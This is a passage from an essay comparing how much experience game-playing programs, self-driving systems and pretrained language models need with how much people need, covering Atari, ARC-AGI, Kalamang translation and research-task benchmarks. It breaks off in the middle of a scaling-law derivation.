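The simplest way to learn more from two hours of play is to train on them repeatedly. DQN already stored its experience and reused it, but it updated its parameters only once for every four actions. A 2023 program called BBF (short for "bigger, better, faster") does best with eight updates per action, 32 times as many as DQN.

So much repetition can damage a network. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tracked a network's parameters as the program replayed old experience at different rates. At higher rates, a few parameters grew further out of proportion to the rest, which makes a network slower to adapt to new situations. To counter this, BBF resets part of its network from time to time. The reset doesn't erase the stored games, so the network can learn from them again.

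A second way is to learn a world model, a predictor of what will happen next. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program with four parts that learn together. An encoder turns the screen into a short list of numbers. The world model predicts the next list and the reward from that list and an action. A policy suggests actions, and a value network estimates how much reward is still to come. After each real action, the training program compares the world model's prediction with the encoder's list for the new screen, so every action provides an error to learn from, even when the score hasn't changed.

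With a world model, the program can plan. Before it acts, it imagines the results of several possible actions and looks further ahead along the most promising ones. It judges each imagined line of play by

value of the line = imagined rewards along the way + estimated value of the position at the end

with later rewards counting slightly less. The program usually plays the action that comes out best. It also trains the policy to suggest what the search preferred, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

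Planning also makes old experience more useful. The rewards from a game in the first ten minutes result from clumsy play, so they are a poor guide to how a better player would do from the same positions. EfficientZero V2 searches again from the stored screens using its current networks, which gives it new estimates without any more play. *World Models* (2026), a survey, traces this method to an earlier program called MuZero Reanalyze. The estimates depend on the accuracy of the world model, so early in training and for recent games, EfficientZero V2 uses the rewards it actually received.

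World models make strange mistakes. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) found that creatures split in two or vanished in imagined scenes from a crafting game. A program that practises in such scenes may learn to deal with things that never happen in the real game.

Learning from less play also takes more computation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports that, on one graphics chip, a program called EMERALD takes 17 hours to learn from two hours of the game Breakout, and another called DIAMOND takes 75. Someone who wants to spare a robot wear and tear can mostly ignore the imagined practice. It is less clear that a comparison between a program and a person should leave it out. People also go over a game in their heads, but nobody knows how much they do this, and it takes up time in which they could be playing.

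The same approach can help language models that learn by acting. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a model learned household tasks in a text-based simulation. It took 102,000 real steps with a world model, while a standard method took 150,000 and succeeded less often.

### Do programs now learn Atari games as fast as people?

After about two hours of play per game, EfficientZero V2 had a mean normalised score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the tester in 15 of the 26 games. Wang and colleagues call this superhuman performance, but the results for single games vary enormously:

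| Game | Random play | Tester | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

The mean is misleading because a program can score far above 1 but hardly ever below 0. Five games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) supply two thirds of the total, and the other 21 average about 1.1. The median, by contrast, can hide very poor results, since it would be the same if the program scored nothing in its 11 worst games. (The printed scores for single games give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from the paper's summary.)

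In Private Eye, a detective has to search a city for clues and take them to the right places. Rewards are rare, so a program that starts by pressing buttons at random seldom finds one, and a world model is little help in planning for rewards the program has never seen.

Researchers increasingly report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the results after leaving out the top and bottom quarters. In 2026, *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* reached an interquartile mean of 1.09, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reached 1.07. In November, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, reached 0.96 by averaging the outputs of five copies of BBF, compared with 0.84 for a single copy. They used fewer updates per action than BBF's best setting,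 to save computation. A single network about five times as large did worse than the original, at 0.72, probably because it memorised its few hours of experience.

None of the three papers compares its program with EfficientZero V2. A rough calculation from EfficientZero V2's scores gives an interquartile mean of about 1.3, so it probably still holds the record.

Even a perfect record on this test would leave people ahead in some ways. According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, the 26 games include none that demand advanced exploration or memory. *JEDI* (2026) adds that all of them are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same results. The tester also scored below the best human players, whose world records average about 1,230 on the normalised scale, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). No program has averaged even 80% of those records, however long it trained.

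### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) recorded how people learn four of these games. The players were new to the game and were told only which keys they could use. They did better than random play within a minute. Within 15 minutes, they reached the tester's level in three of the four games, and within a few minutes they passed the scores that an improved version of DQN got after 115 hours. The study plotted each player's best score so far, which somewhat overstates how well people played, but not enough to explain so large a difference.

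Tsividis and colleagues then tested what helps beginners at Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The figures are average scores in a player's first episode:

| Preparation | First score |
|---|---|
| None | 356 |
| None, and with the animals blurred | 417 |
| Watching a good player for 86 seconds | 1,144 |
| Reading the instruction manual | 1,848 |

Unaided players needed about five minutes to improve as much as others did from the manual or the video. EfficientZero V2 scores 1,136 after two hours, about the same as a person's starting score after watching someone else play for a minute and a half. The manual is a good example of what Turing called an unemotional channel. It raised scores without giving any reward, and because it shows no moves to copy, Tsividis and colleagues infer that people used it to build a mental model of the game.

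Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how well people play when they can't rely on what they already know. They designed a game in which the player must climb ladders, avoid spikes and a monster, fetch a key and reach a door. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same layout and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version.

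| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| A background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
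| Decoy blocks all over the platforms | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden at once | over 20 minutes | 40 |

Players did worse when they couldn't use their knowledge that keys open doors, but worse still when they could no longer tell which things were objects, or assume that things that look alike behave alike. Infants develop these general assumptions earliest. They have a basic notion of an object by two months, but take until about 18 to 24 months to recognise particular objects quickly.

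Blurring the animals in Frostbite made no clear difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because players could still see that the animals were objects, and knowing what a bird is doesn't help much in a game where birds push people about. The Frostbite averages were also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

These cues seem to explain only part of people's advantage. In a smaller game of the same kind, people needed about 3,000 key presses and a learning program needed about 4 million, over a thousand times as many. Hiding all the cues in the larger game slowed people down about elevenfold. The real effect was probably greater, since many players gave up before finishing, but it seems unlikely to reach a thousandfold. Even without the cues, players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left and that a game has a goal. When Dubey and colleagues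 also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

The program's results support the idea that people slowed down because they lost the use of their knowledge, not because the pictures were busier. Most of the changes made no difference to the program, because it had none of the knowledge they took away. It needed nearly twice as many actions only when similar things stopped looking similar. Its type of network has a prior of its own, since it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen.

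Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much reward as people did.

### A program with human-like assumptions

If people learn quickly because of what they assume, a program with similar assumptions should learn quickly too. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing a program called EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games in which every object was a plain coloured block.

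EMPA is built on the assumptions that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same colour behave alike, and that they affect one another only on contact. Objects may also move by themselves, chase or flee, and winning or losing depends on whether any objects of some kind are left. With ten kinds of object, these assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, so picking out the right one takes about 125 bits of information. EMPA gets this information from everything that happens on the screen, and updates the probability of each set of rules as it plays. The programs that treated praise as a message made the same kind of update after each reaction from a teacher.

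EMPA explores by bringing together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch. Once it has a likely set of rules, it simulates the game and plans how to win, with subgoals such as fetching a key before going to the door.

Tsividis and colleagues measured how efficiently a player learned by multiplying the share of levels won by the number won per step. By this measure, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and ahead of them on about two thirds. The improved DQN was over a hundred times less efficient than people on 67 games, and over ten thousand times less efficient on 22. In one game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA and the median person both won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The improved DQN took 250,000 steps to win the first two levels, and had not won a third after a million. When EMPA explored at random instead of seeking out new contacts,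 it failed about as often as the improved DQN.

This is the best evidence that a machine with the right assumptions can learn a game as fast as a person. But EMPA's assumptions matched the games very closely. It received a list of objects and positions instead of a picture, and it described its guesses in the same programming language the designers had used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less neatly.

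A language model may be able to supply assumptions that nobody has coded by hand. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model is given a description of a game and a few recorded matches, and writes a Python simulator that another program can use for planning. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a language model writes and improves programs that play Atari games. The programs do about as well as networks trained by reward, with far less play. But people have been writing about Atari games online for decades, so the model may have already known the rules. The next section covers how trained models handle puzzle games they have not seen before.

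Programs without such knowledge sometimes get help that the headline figures leave out. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares people and machines on games of this kind, used easy warm-up levels designed for EfficientZero V2 but did not count the steps it spent on them when comparing it with people.

### Minecraft and StarCraft

Longer games make exploration harder still. To get a diamond in Minecraft, a game about digging and building in a vast world, a player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to make better tools and dig deep underground. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a program called DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without human examples. Every copy succeeded within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. The two times aren't directly comparable,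 because the 20 minutes doesn't include the time the player spent learning.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a program called Dreamer 4 without letting it play the real game until the test. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. It first learned to predict the next moments of video, then to imitate the players and predict which events would earn a reward. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own world model.

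In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time, and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An earlier program that imitated 270,000 hours of video seldom got beyond making sticks. Practice in the world model helped Dreamer 4 most with the hardest steps. But it also had help with planning, from a fixed list of instructions for which item to get next. And the 2,541 hours of recorded play it learned from amount to over a year of full-time work by people who could already play.

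Video is plentiful, but it rarely comes with a record of which keys the player pressed. Encouragingly, when Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but supplied the key presses for only 100 hours of it, the world model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with the full record. It reached 85% of the possible improvement on one measure and 100% on another. People may do something similar when they watch others for years and then need only a little practice of their own.

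The figures for the strategy game StarCraft II are far larger. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, in 2019. It first imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played against versions of itself for about 13,300 years. People outside DeepMind calculated both totals. AlphaStar is usually compared with a person who becomes competitive in well under a year, but not all competitive players are Grandmasters, so the two learners are not at the same level. AlphaStar also practised without a world model. Since simulated matches are easy to run, its developers had no strong reason to limit how many it played.

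### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of lessons, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, over 300,000 times as far. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system.

The learner driver has had 16 years of practice at seeing, judging distances and guessing what other people will do. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that even counting those years, the companies have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. The ratio depends on the company. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's mileage comes to 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as many, and Tesla's to about 3,600 times as many.

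Neither mileage measures the amount of training data, however. A system learns very little from most miles, and companies can pick out the few in which something unusual happened. Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, which the road total leaves out. People and machines have to meet different standards, too. People can qualify to drive while they are still much more likely to crash than experienced drivers, whereas a company that removes the driver has to prepare for events a person may never meet. There is a little over one death per hundred million miles on American roads, so a company needs enormous mileage just to find out how safe its cars are.

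The car's computer also limits the size of the network that steers, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance. Waymo and Tesla both train large world models in data centres, but the steering network has to fit in the vehicle. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, room for at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but if it is about one, the brain is some 3,000 times larger than the largest network that would fit.

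These points explain much of the difference in miles, but not all of it. If earlier experience explained the whole difference, a company could let a general learning program explore virtual worlds and watch videos for the equivalent of 16 years, then give it 20 hours of driving lessons. Nobody has made this work, though it would greatly reduce road testing. The obstacle might be too little computing power or an inadequate learning method, and we can't tell which from the mileage figures.

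### Learning to control a robot

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. The operator has been picking up cups since infancy and only has to learn how the controls move the arm, while the robot's program also has to learn about cups.

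Experiments with simulated robots show that much of the difficulty lies in interpreting images. Wang and colleagues taught EfficientZero V2 to make a four-legged robot walk. When the program received exact measurements of the robot's body, it scored 926 out of 1,000 after 100,000 actions. When it had to work from camera pictures, it scored 433 after twice as much practice. People who try a new game or machine already know how to interpret what they see, so comparisons with an untrained network also count the practice the network needs to learn this.

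Manual skills take more practice. Wang and colleagues cite a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes in a robot hand by sight. That is practical in a simulator, but a physical robot hand taking ten actions a second would need almost four months without a break.

World models may let robots do more of this practice in imagination. Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on video of real robots. A person could then steer the imagined robot in real time and make it pick up objects, turn over a bowl or move a towel, with believable results. The researchers did not train a controller inside this model and try it on a real robot, so the experiment did not measure how much real practice this would save.

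## How few examples does an already trained model need?

People bring years of experience to any new task, so it is fairer to compare them with a pretrained model than with an untrained network. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this argument about learner drivers. By the same reasoning, a model's pretraining on trillions of tokens of text corresponds to a person's earlier experience, and the comparison should count only the examples of a new task that the model needs afterwards.

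### A new letter from one example

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviews a test of learning from one example that the three researchers published in 2015. The test uses handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The learner sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. People got 4.5% of these wrong, though they answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. An ordinary image network already trained on 964 characters from other alphabets got 13.5% wrong.

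Lake and his colleagues also wrote a program, BPL, that had an error rate of only 3.3%. It treats a character as a series of strokes that a person draws, made of parts that recur in other characters. It learned from recordings of people drawing as well as from finished pictures.

By 2018 the best network had an error rate of 1.5%, but it had studied many more characters beforehand, including rotated copies that counted as new ones. Lake and colleagues retested another leading type of network with different amounts of preparation:

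| Characters studied beforehand | Network's errors | BPL's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3,856, including rotated copies | 6.0% | not reported |
| 964, from 30 alphabets | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| about 146, from 5 alphabets | about 30% | about 4% |

In every row, the learner sees just one example of the new character, so the differences between rows come from the learner's prior. Most people have learned only one or two alphabets.

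Networks have since become close to optimal at this task, according to *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024). The original challenge also required a single program to break a character into strokes, draw new examples of it and invent new characters. As of 2019, no new program had attempted all of this.

### Learning from the input

In-context learning can work from very few examples. Suppose somebody invents a notation for strings of beads and gives a model these lines, with the last one unfinished:

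| Notation | Beads |
|---|---|
| {R B} | red, blue, blue, red |
| {R R B} | red, red, blue, blue, red, red |
| {B R R} | |

The first line fits at least two rules. The brackets could mean "write the list, then its mirror image" or "write the list, then the same list with the colours exchanged". In the second line, red, red, blue is followed by its mirror image, blue, red, red. Exchanging the colours would have given blue, blue, red, so only the mirror rule fits, and the last line should be blue, red, red, red, red, blue.

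The model fills in the last line by predicting the next token, as it does with any text. Everything in the input affects that prediction, so the two examples make "blue" a likely first word and "red" a likely second. But countless rules besides the plain mirror rule fit both examples, such as one that mirrors only lists beginning with red. The model follows the plain mirror rule because of what it learned in pretraining, just as a person follows it because of earlier experience. Two examples are enough only if the learner already treats most of the other rules as unlikely.

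### Puzzles with a handful of examples

ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles from 2019, tests this ability on pictures. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *H-ARC* (2024), the average volunteer solved 47.8% of the harder set on the first attempt and 60.2% within two attempts. In November 2026 results from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, the best models solved 98.5% of a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and up to 95.8% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor.

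Some of that success probably comes from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation suspects this has happened, intentionally or not. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without saying which colour each number stood for, the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta.

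The newest test consists of games instead of still pictures. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished. It scores a model on each level by

score = (actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

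with a cap so that one brilliant level cannot dominate the result. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. The human figure is the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, it expected the number of actions to go on separating people from machines. That lasted about six months:

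| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The model wrote down each game's rules in a compact code of its own and used them to plan its moves. By this measure, a trained model now learns an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical successful player.

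The model uses fewer actions by doing far more computation. A run through 55 games cost over $300 a game, while the foundation paid its volunteers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The games are simpler than most of life, since the same action always has the same effect and each game has a fixed goal. Developers could also have trained their models on similar games after March. The foundation had warned that such training would raise scores without making a model better at anything else.

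### Do such tests favour people?

The designers of the ARC tests tried to require only knowledge that everyone has, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and things fall. This makes the tests fair between people, but a learner without those assumptions starts at a disadvantage. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, point out that the rules in the puzzles come from what people observe in the visual and physical world. People solve the puzzles by analogy with what they have seen before, as well as from the examples.

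To test how well a network could do with visual assumptions alone, they trained one without any text. It had only 18 million parameters, and its design and training encouraged it to treat nearby cells as related and a shape as the same when it moves or grows. It solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and several such networks together solved 60.4%, about the same as the average person. The network still needed many examples. It first trained on about 400,000 pairs of grids, then trained again briefly on the examples in each new puzzle. But the result supports the idea that people's early lead on these puzzles came partly from sharing the designers' assumptions about the world. People might do much worse on puzzles with rules that no person would find natural, as they did when Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a video game.

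### A new language from a book

Languages are a more practical test, because people often learn them as adults from grammar books and dictionaries. Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, is almost absent from the internet but has a long grammar book. Researchers put the book in a model's input and ask for translations, which they score from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters match a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) gives scores for translation into Kalamang of 45.8 for an early system, 57.0 for a linguist who learned from the same materials, and 59.1 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

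Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubt that this was a fair contest. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the linguist may have learned from the test itself. They also examined which parts of the book helped a smaller Gemini model, using a stricter score:

| What the model received | Score into Kalamang |
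|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 |
| Only the grammatical explanations | 22.6 |
| Only the example sentences, with word-by-word notes | 33.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the text, but adding them to the examples raised the score by only 0.7 points. This model learned mostly from the example sentences and hardly at all from the explanations of the rules.

A year later, *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Camlang, a language invented so that no model could have been trained on it. With a grammar book and a dictionary, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 47% of simple questions in Camlang correctly, compared with 98% of the same questions in English. A human participant got 87% in Camlang with the same two books. The 40-point gap between them is large, but the human score comes from only one person.

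Newer models are much better at this kind of learning. In the International Linguistics Olympiad, school students get a few sentences in a little-known language, with translations, and have to work out the language's rules and translate new sentences. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues) describes how the 2026 jury marked models' answers by the rules it uses for students, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The problems had been secret, so no model could have trained on them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. The contestants are much better at such problems than most adults, so this is strong evidence that a model can learn a system of rules from very few examples.

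The jury did notice that students found one compact analysis that explained a whole problem, while models worked question by question and sometimes gave contradictory answers. Sánchez and colleagues had asked for a separate explanation for each question, which may have encouraged the question-by-question approach.

Models can also pick up single words from their input. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. Giving a model with 9 billion parameters a dictionary entry for each word in a sentence raised its translation scores by an average of 9.8 points for languages with wholly invented vocabularies. The average gain was 5.1 points for languages that borrow from natural languages, whose words the model could often guess. They did not test people. Some tests of this kind require something odder than learning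 a word. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) objects to one in which models had to pretend that "glart" meant both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing.

### Learning from experiments

A researcher faces a harder version of the same problem, because each example is an experiment that takes time and money. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing training text for a model, and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. The experts and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone, so coding skill did not count. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for 40 hours.

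The measure is a ratio of chip time:

multiplier = time the best expert needed / time the model needed, to reach the same score

If the expert's final result took all 40 hours and the model matches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn got this figure by comparing Opus 5.5 with the earlier Opus 5, and Opus 5 with the experts. They did this because a direct comparison ignores anything a model achieves beyond the experts' best score. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving it out for everyone hardly changed the result.

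This is a kind of sample efficiency, but it counts hours of computation rather than experiments, and it leaves out the computation the model uses to think. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though that gain could be due to chance. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 still cost only $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

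The tasks leave out much of what researchers do. Somebody else had already chosen the problem, and a quick, reliable score showed whether each idea had worked. On four of the tasks, the researchers hid the score and told Opus 5 only that one existed. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop is uncertain, and the experts never had to work without the score. Models also judged results less carefully. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

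None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' solutions did either, so this is better evidence about the tasks than about a difference between people and models. The experts and the model also started with very unequal prior knowledge. The experts had worked in related areas and spent 4 to 16 hours reading before they began, whereas the model had trained on far more text than anyone could read.

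### What does each added skill cost?

These results seem hard to reconcile with the amount developers spend on teaching models new skills. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that each added skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. The model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each practice task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel is comparing pretrained models with people who are already educated. Even if pretraining makes up for a missing childhood, he says, an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

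His evidence is job advertisements and the billions of dollars a year that data companies earn, which show what developers buy but not the minimum a model needs. A company selling a model to millions of people wants it to handle every unusual document they might send, so it may hire hundreds of experts. Published experiments have sometimes needed much less. Cai and colleagues used a teacher's solutions to only about 20 problems per round, and R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem in a training step, still many more than a student makes.

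In a later essay, *The next paradigm*, Patel argues that developers can make up for inefficient training only where practice is easy to repeat. They can build a simulated office program and let a model use it a million times. They can't do that for starting a business or winning a court case, where one attempt may take months or years and nobody can rerun it with a small change.

*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* replies that the figure is "measuring the wrong loop". On this view, training produces the learner, and the learning that resembles a person's happens when someone uses the model. Patel's programming student should then be compared with a model that has the new language's manual in its input. The olympiad and the ARC games support this reply, at least for tasks that a model can learn within one session. But developers would have little reason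 to pay for so many experts if a manual were always enough.

### Does the learning last?

A model loses what it learns from its input when the session ends, unless someone saves it. Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After a mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes this comparison and replies that a model can still learn things like a user's preferences, though not radically new abilities, through stored notes and small additions to its parameters.

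The ARC games show how much a model can lose when it relies on notes. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score came from a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning from one action to the next. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. At the lowest reasoning setting above none, it scored 17.5% with notes, compared with 98% when its reasoning was preserved. So the notes kept much of what the model had learned, but far from all of it, even within a single game.

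Saving the whole input might not be enough either. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model reading its input can only choose among ideas its training has equipped it to consider, however much text it can take in. Someone who spends years in a new field ends up with ideas they could not have formed at the start. The olympiad does not settle this, because its unfamiliar languages are built from familiar things such as verbs and suffixes.

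Researchers are working on ways to make the learning permanent. One is to store a long text in a compact form that the model can reuse, so it doesn't have to process a 100,000-token grammar book again in every session. *Cartridges* (2025) tries this with the Kalamang book. *SIEVE* (2026) aims to write such material into the model's parameters from few examples. For Kalamang, it divides the material into units such as single grammar rules, groups of word translations and example sentences. Self-distillation has the same aim.

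A trained language model can learn a single new word with a tiny change to its parameters. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes experiments in which Hewitt and others trained one new embedding and left every other parameter alone. The model could then explain the new meaning in ordinary words, even when English had no direct equivalent.

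Learning a whole vocabulary permanently takes more data. When Jeong and colleagues trained a model on translations instead of giving it a dictionary, its scores for languages with invented vocabularies stayed low for the first 16,000 tokens, then rose steeply. Permanent changes can also damage what a model has already learned, as Thinking Machines Lab found when it trained a model on company documents.

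## Why do networks need more data than people?

A pretrained model can work out an unfamiliar game or language from very few examples, but only after training on at least fifty thousand times as much text as a person hears and reads by adulthood. There are four common explanations. Evolution may have given people a head start, brains are larger than networks, developers had little reason to use less text, and people may learn by a better method. All four could be partly true, so the important question is how much of the difference each explains.

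### What the genome can hold

The human genome is too small for evolution to have pretrained a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 2 bits per pair, or 0.75 gigabytes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel makes the same argument with a figure of 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte per pair. He guesses that a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would need 2.5 terabytes, over 3,000 times the capacity of the genome.

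A list of the brain's connections wouldn't fit in the genome either, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which of some 100 billion nerve cells each one leads to. The full list would be about 600,000 times too long. Genes can only supply rules for growing the connections, and much of the remaining detail has to come from experience.

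The human genome could hold a small trained network. Its 0.75 gigabytes is enough for 1.5 billion parameters at half a byte each, as many as OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019. But the genome also has to encode the rest of the body, and it clearly doesn't contain a language, since a baby born to Korean speakers and adopted in Peru grows up speaking Spanish as well as anyone there.

The genome could hold a layout for the brain, rules for learning, and innate rewards such as the relief of hunger or the pleasure of finding something new. These need not take up much space, since the code that trains a language model can fit in a few hundred lines and the genome has room for tens of thousands of such programs. A few assumptions can also help learning a lot. EMPA, the program built on the assumption that the world consists of objects that affect each other on contact, learned most of its 90 games about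 as efficiently as people did.

The researcher Adam Marblestone has argued that innate rewards were evolution's most important discovery. The best evidence that such rewards help comes from work on curiosity. Agent57, a program from 2020, gets an extra reward for reaching situations it has not seen before. It beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection, including Private Eye, where programs without such a reward hardly score. But Agent57 needed vastly more practice than a person, so curiosity alone doesn't make a program learn quickly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has written a good deal about innate rewards, doubts that they explain much of the difference in how many examples people and networks need.

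The genome is therefore too small for people to be born with the equivalent of a pretrained model. Evolution could still explain why people need less data, because it may have found a much better way to learn, but that explanation is incomplete without an account of what evolution found.

### Would a bigger network need less text?

If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is only a guess, the brain is about 20 times as large as a model with 5 trillion parameters. Larger networks usually learn more from the same text, so the brain's size might explain why people need less text.

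A formula from 2022 gives a way to estimate the effect. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that the results roughly followed

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and L is the model's average surprise at each token of new text. Researchers call L the loss. E is the surprise that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little text.

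Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so 1% more parameters costs as much computation as 1% more text. A developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the lowest loss at the point where both would bring the same improvement:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Models at this point are compute-optimal, and their size penalty is b/a times their data penalty. With unlimited parameters, the size penalty would disappear. The data penalty could then grow to 1 + b/a times its old value before the loss returned to where it was. Because the data penalty depends on D^b, the amount of text could fall by a factor of

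(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

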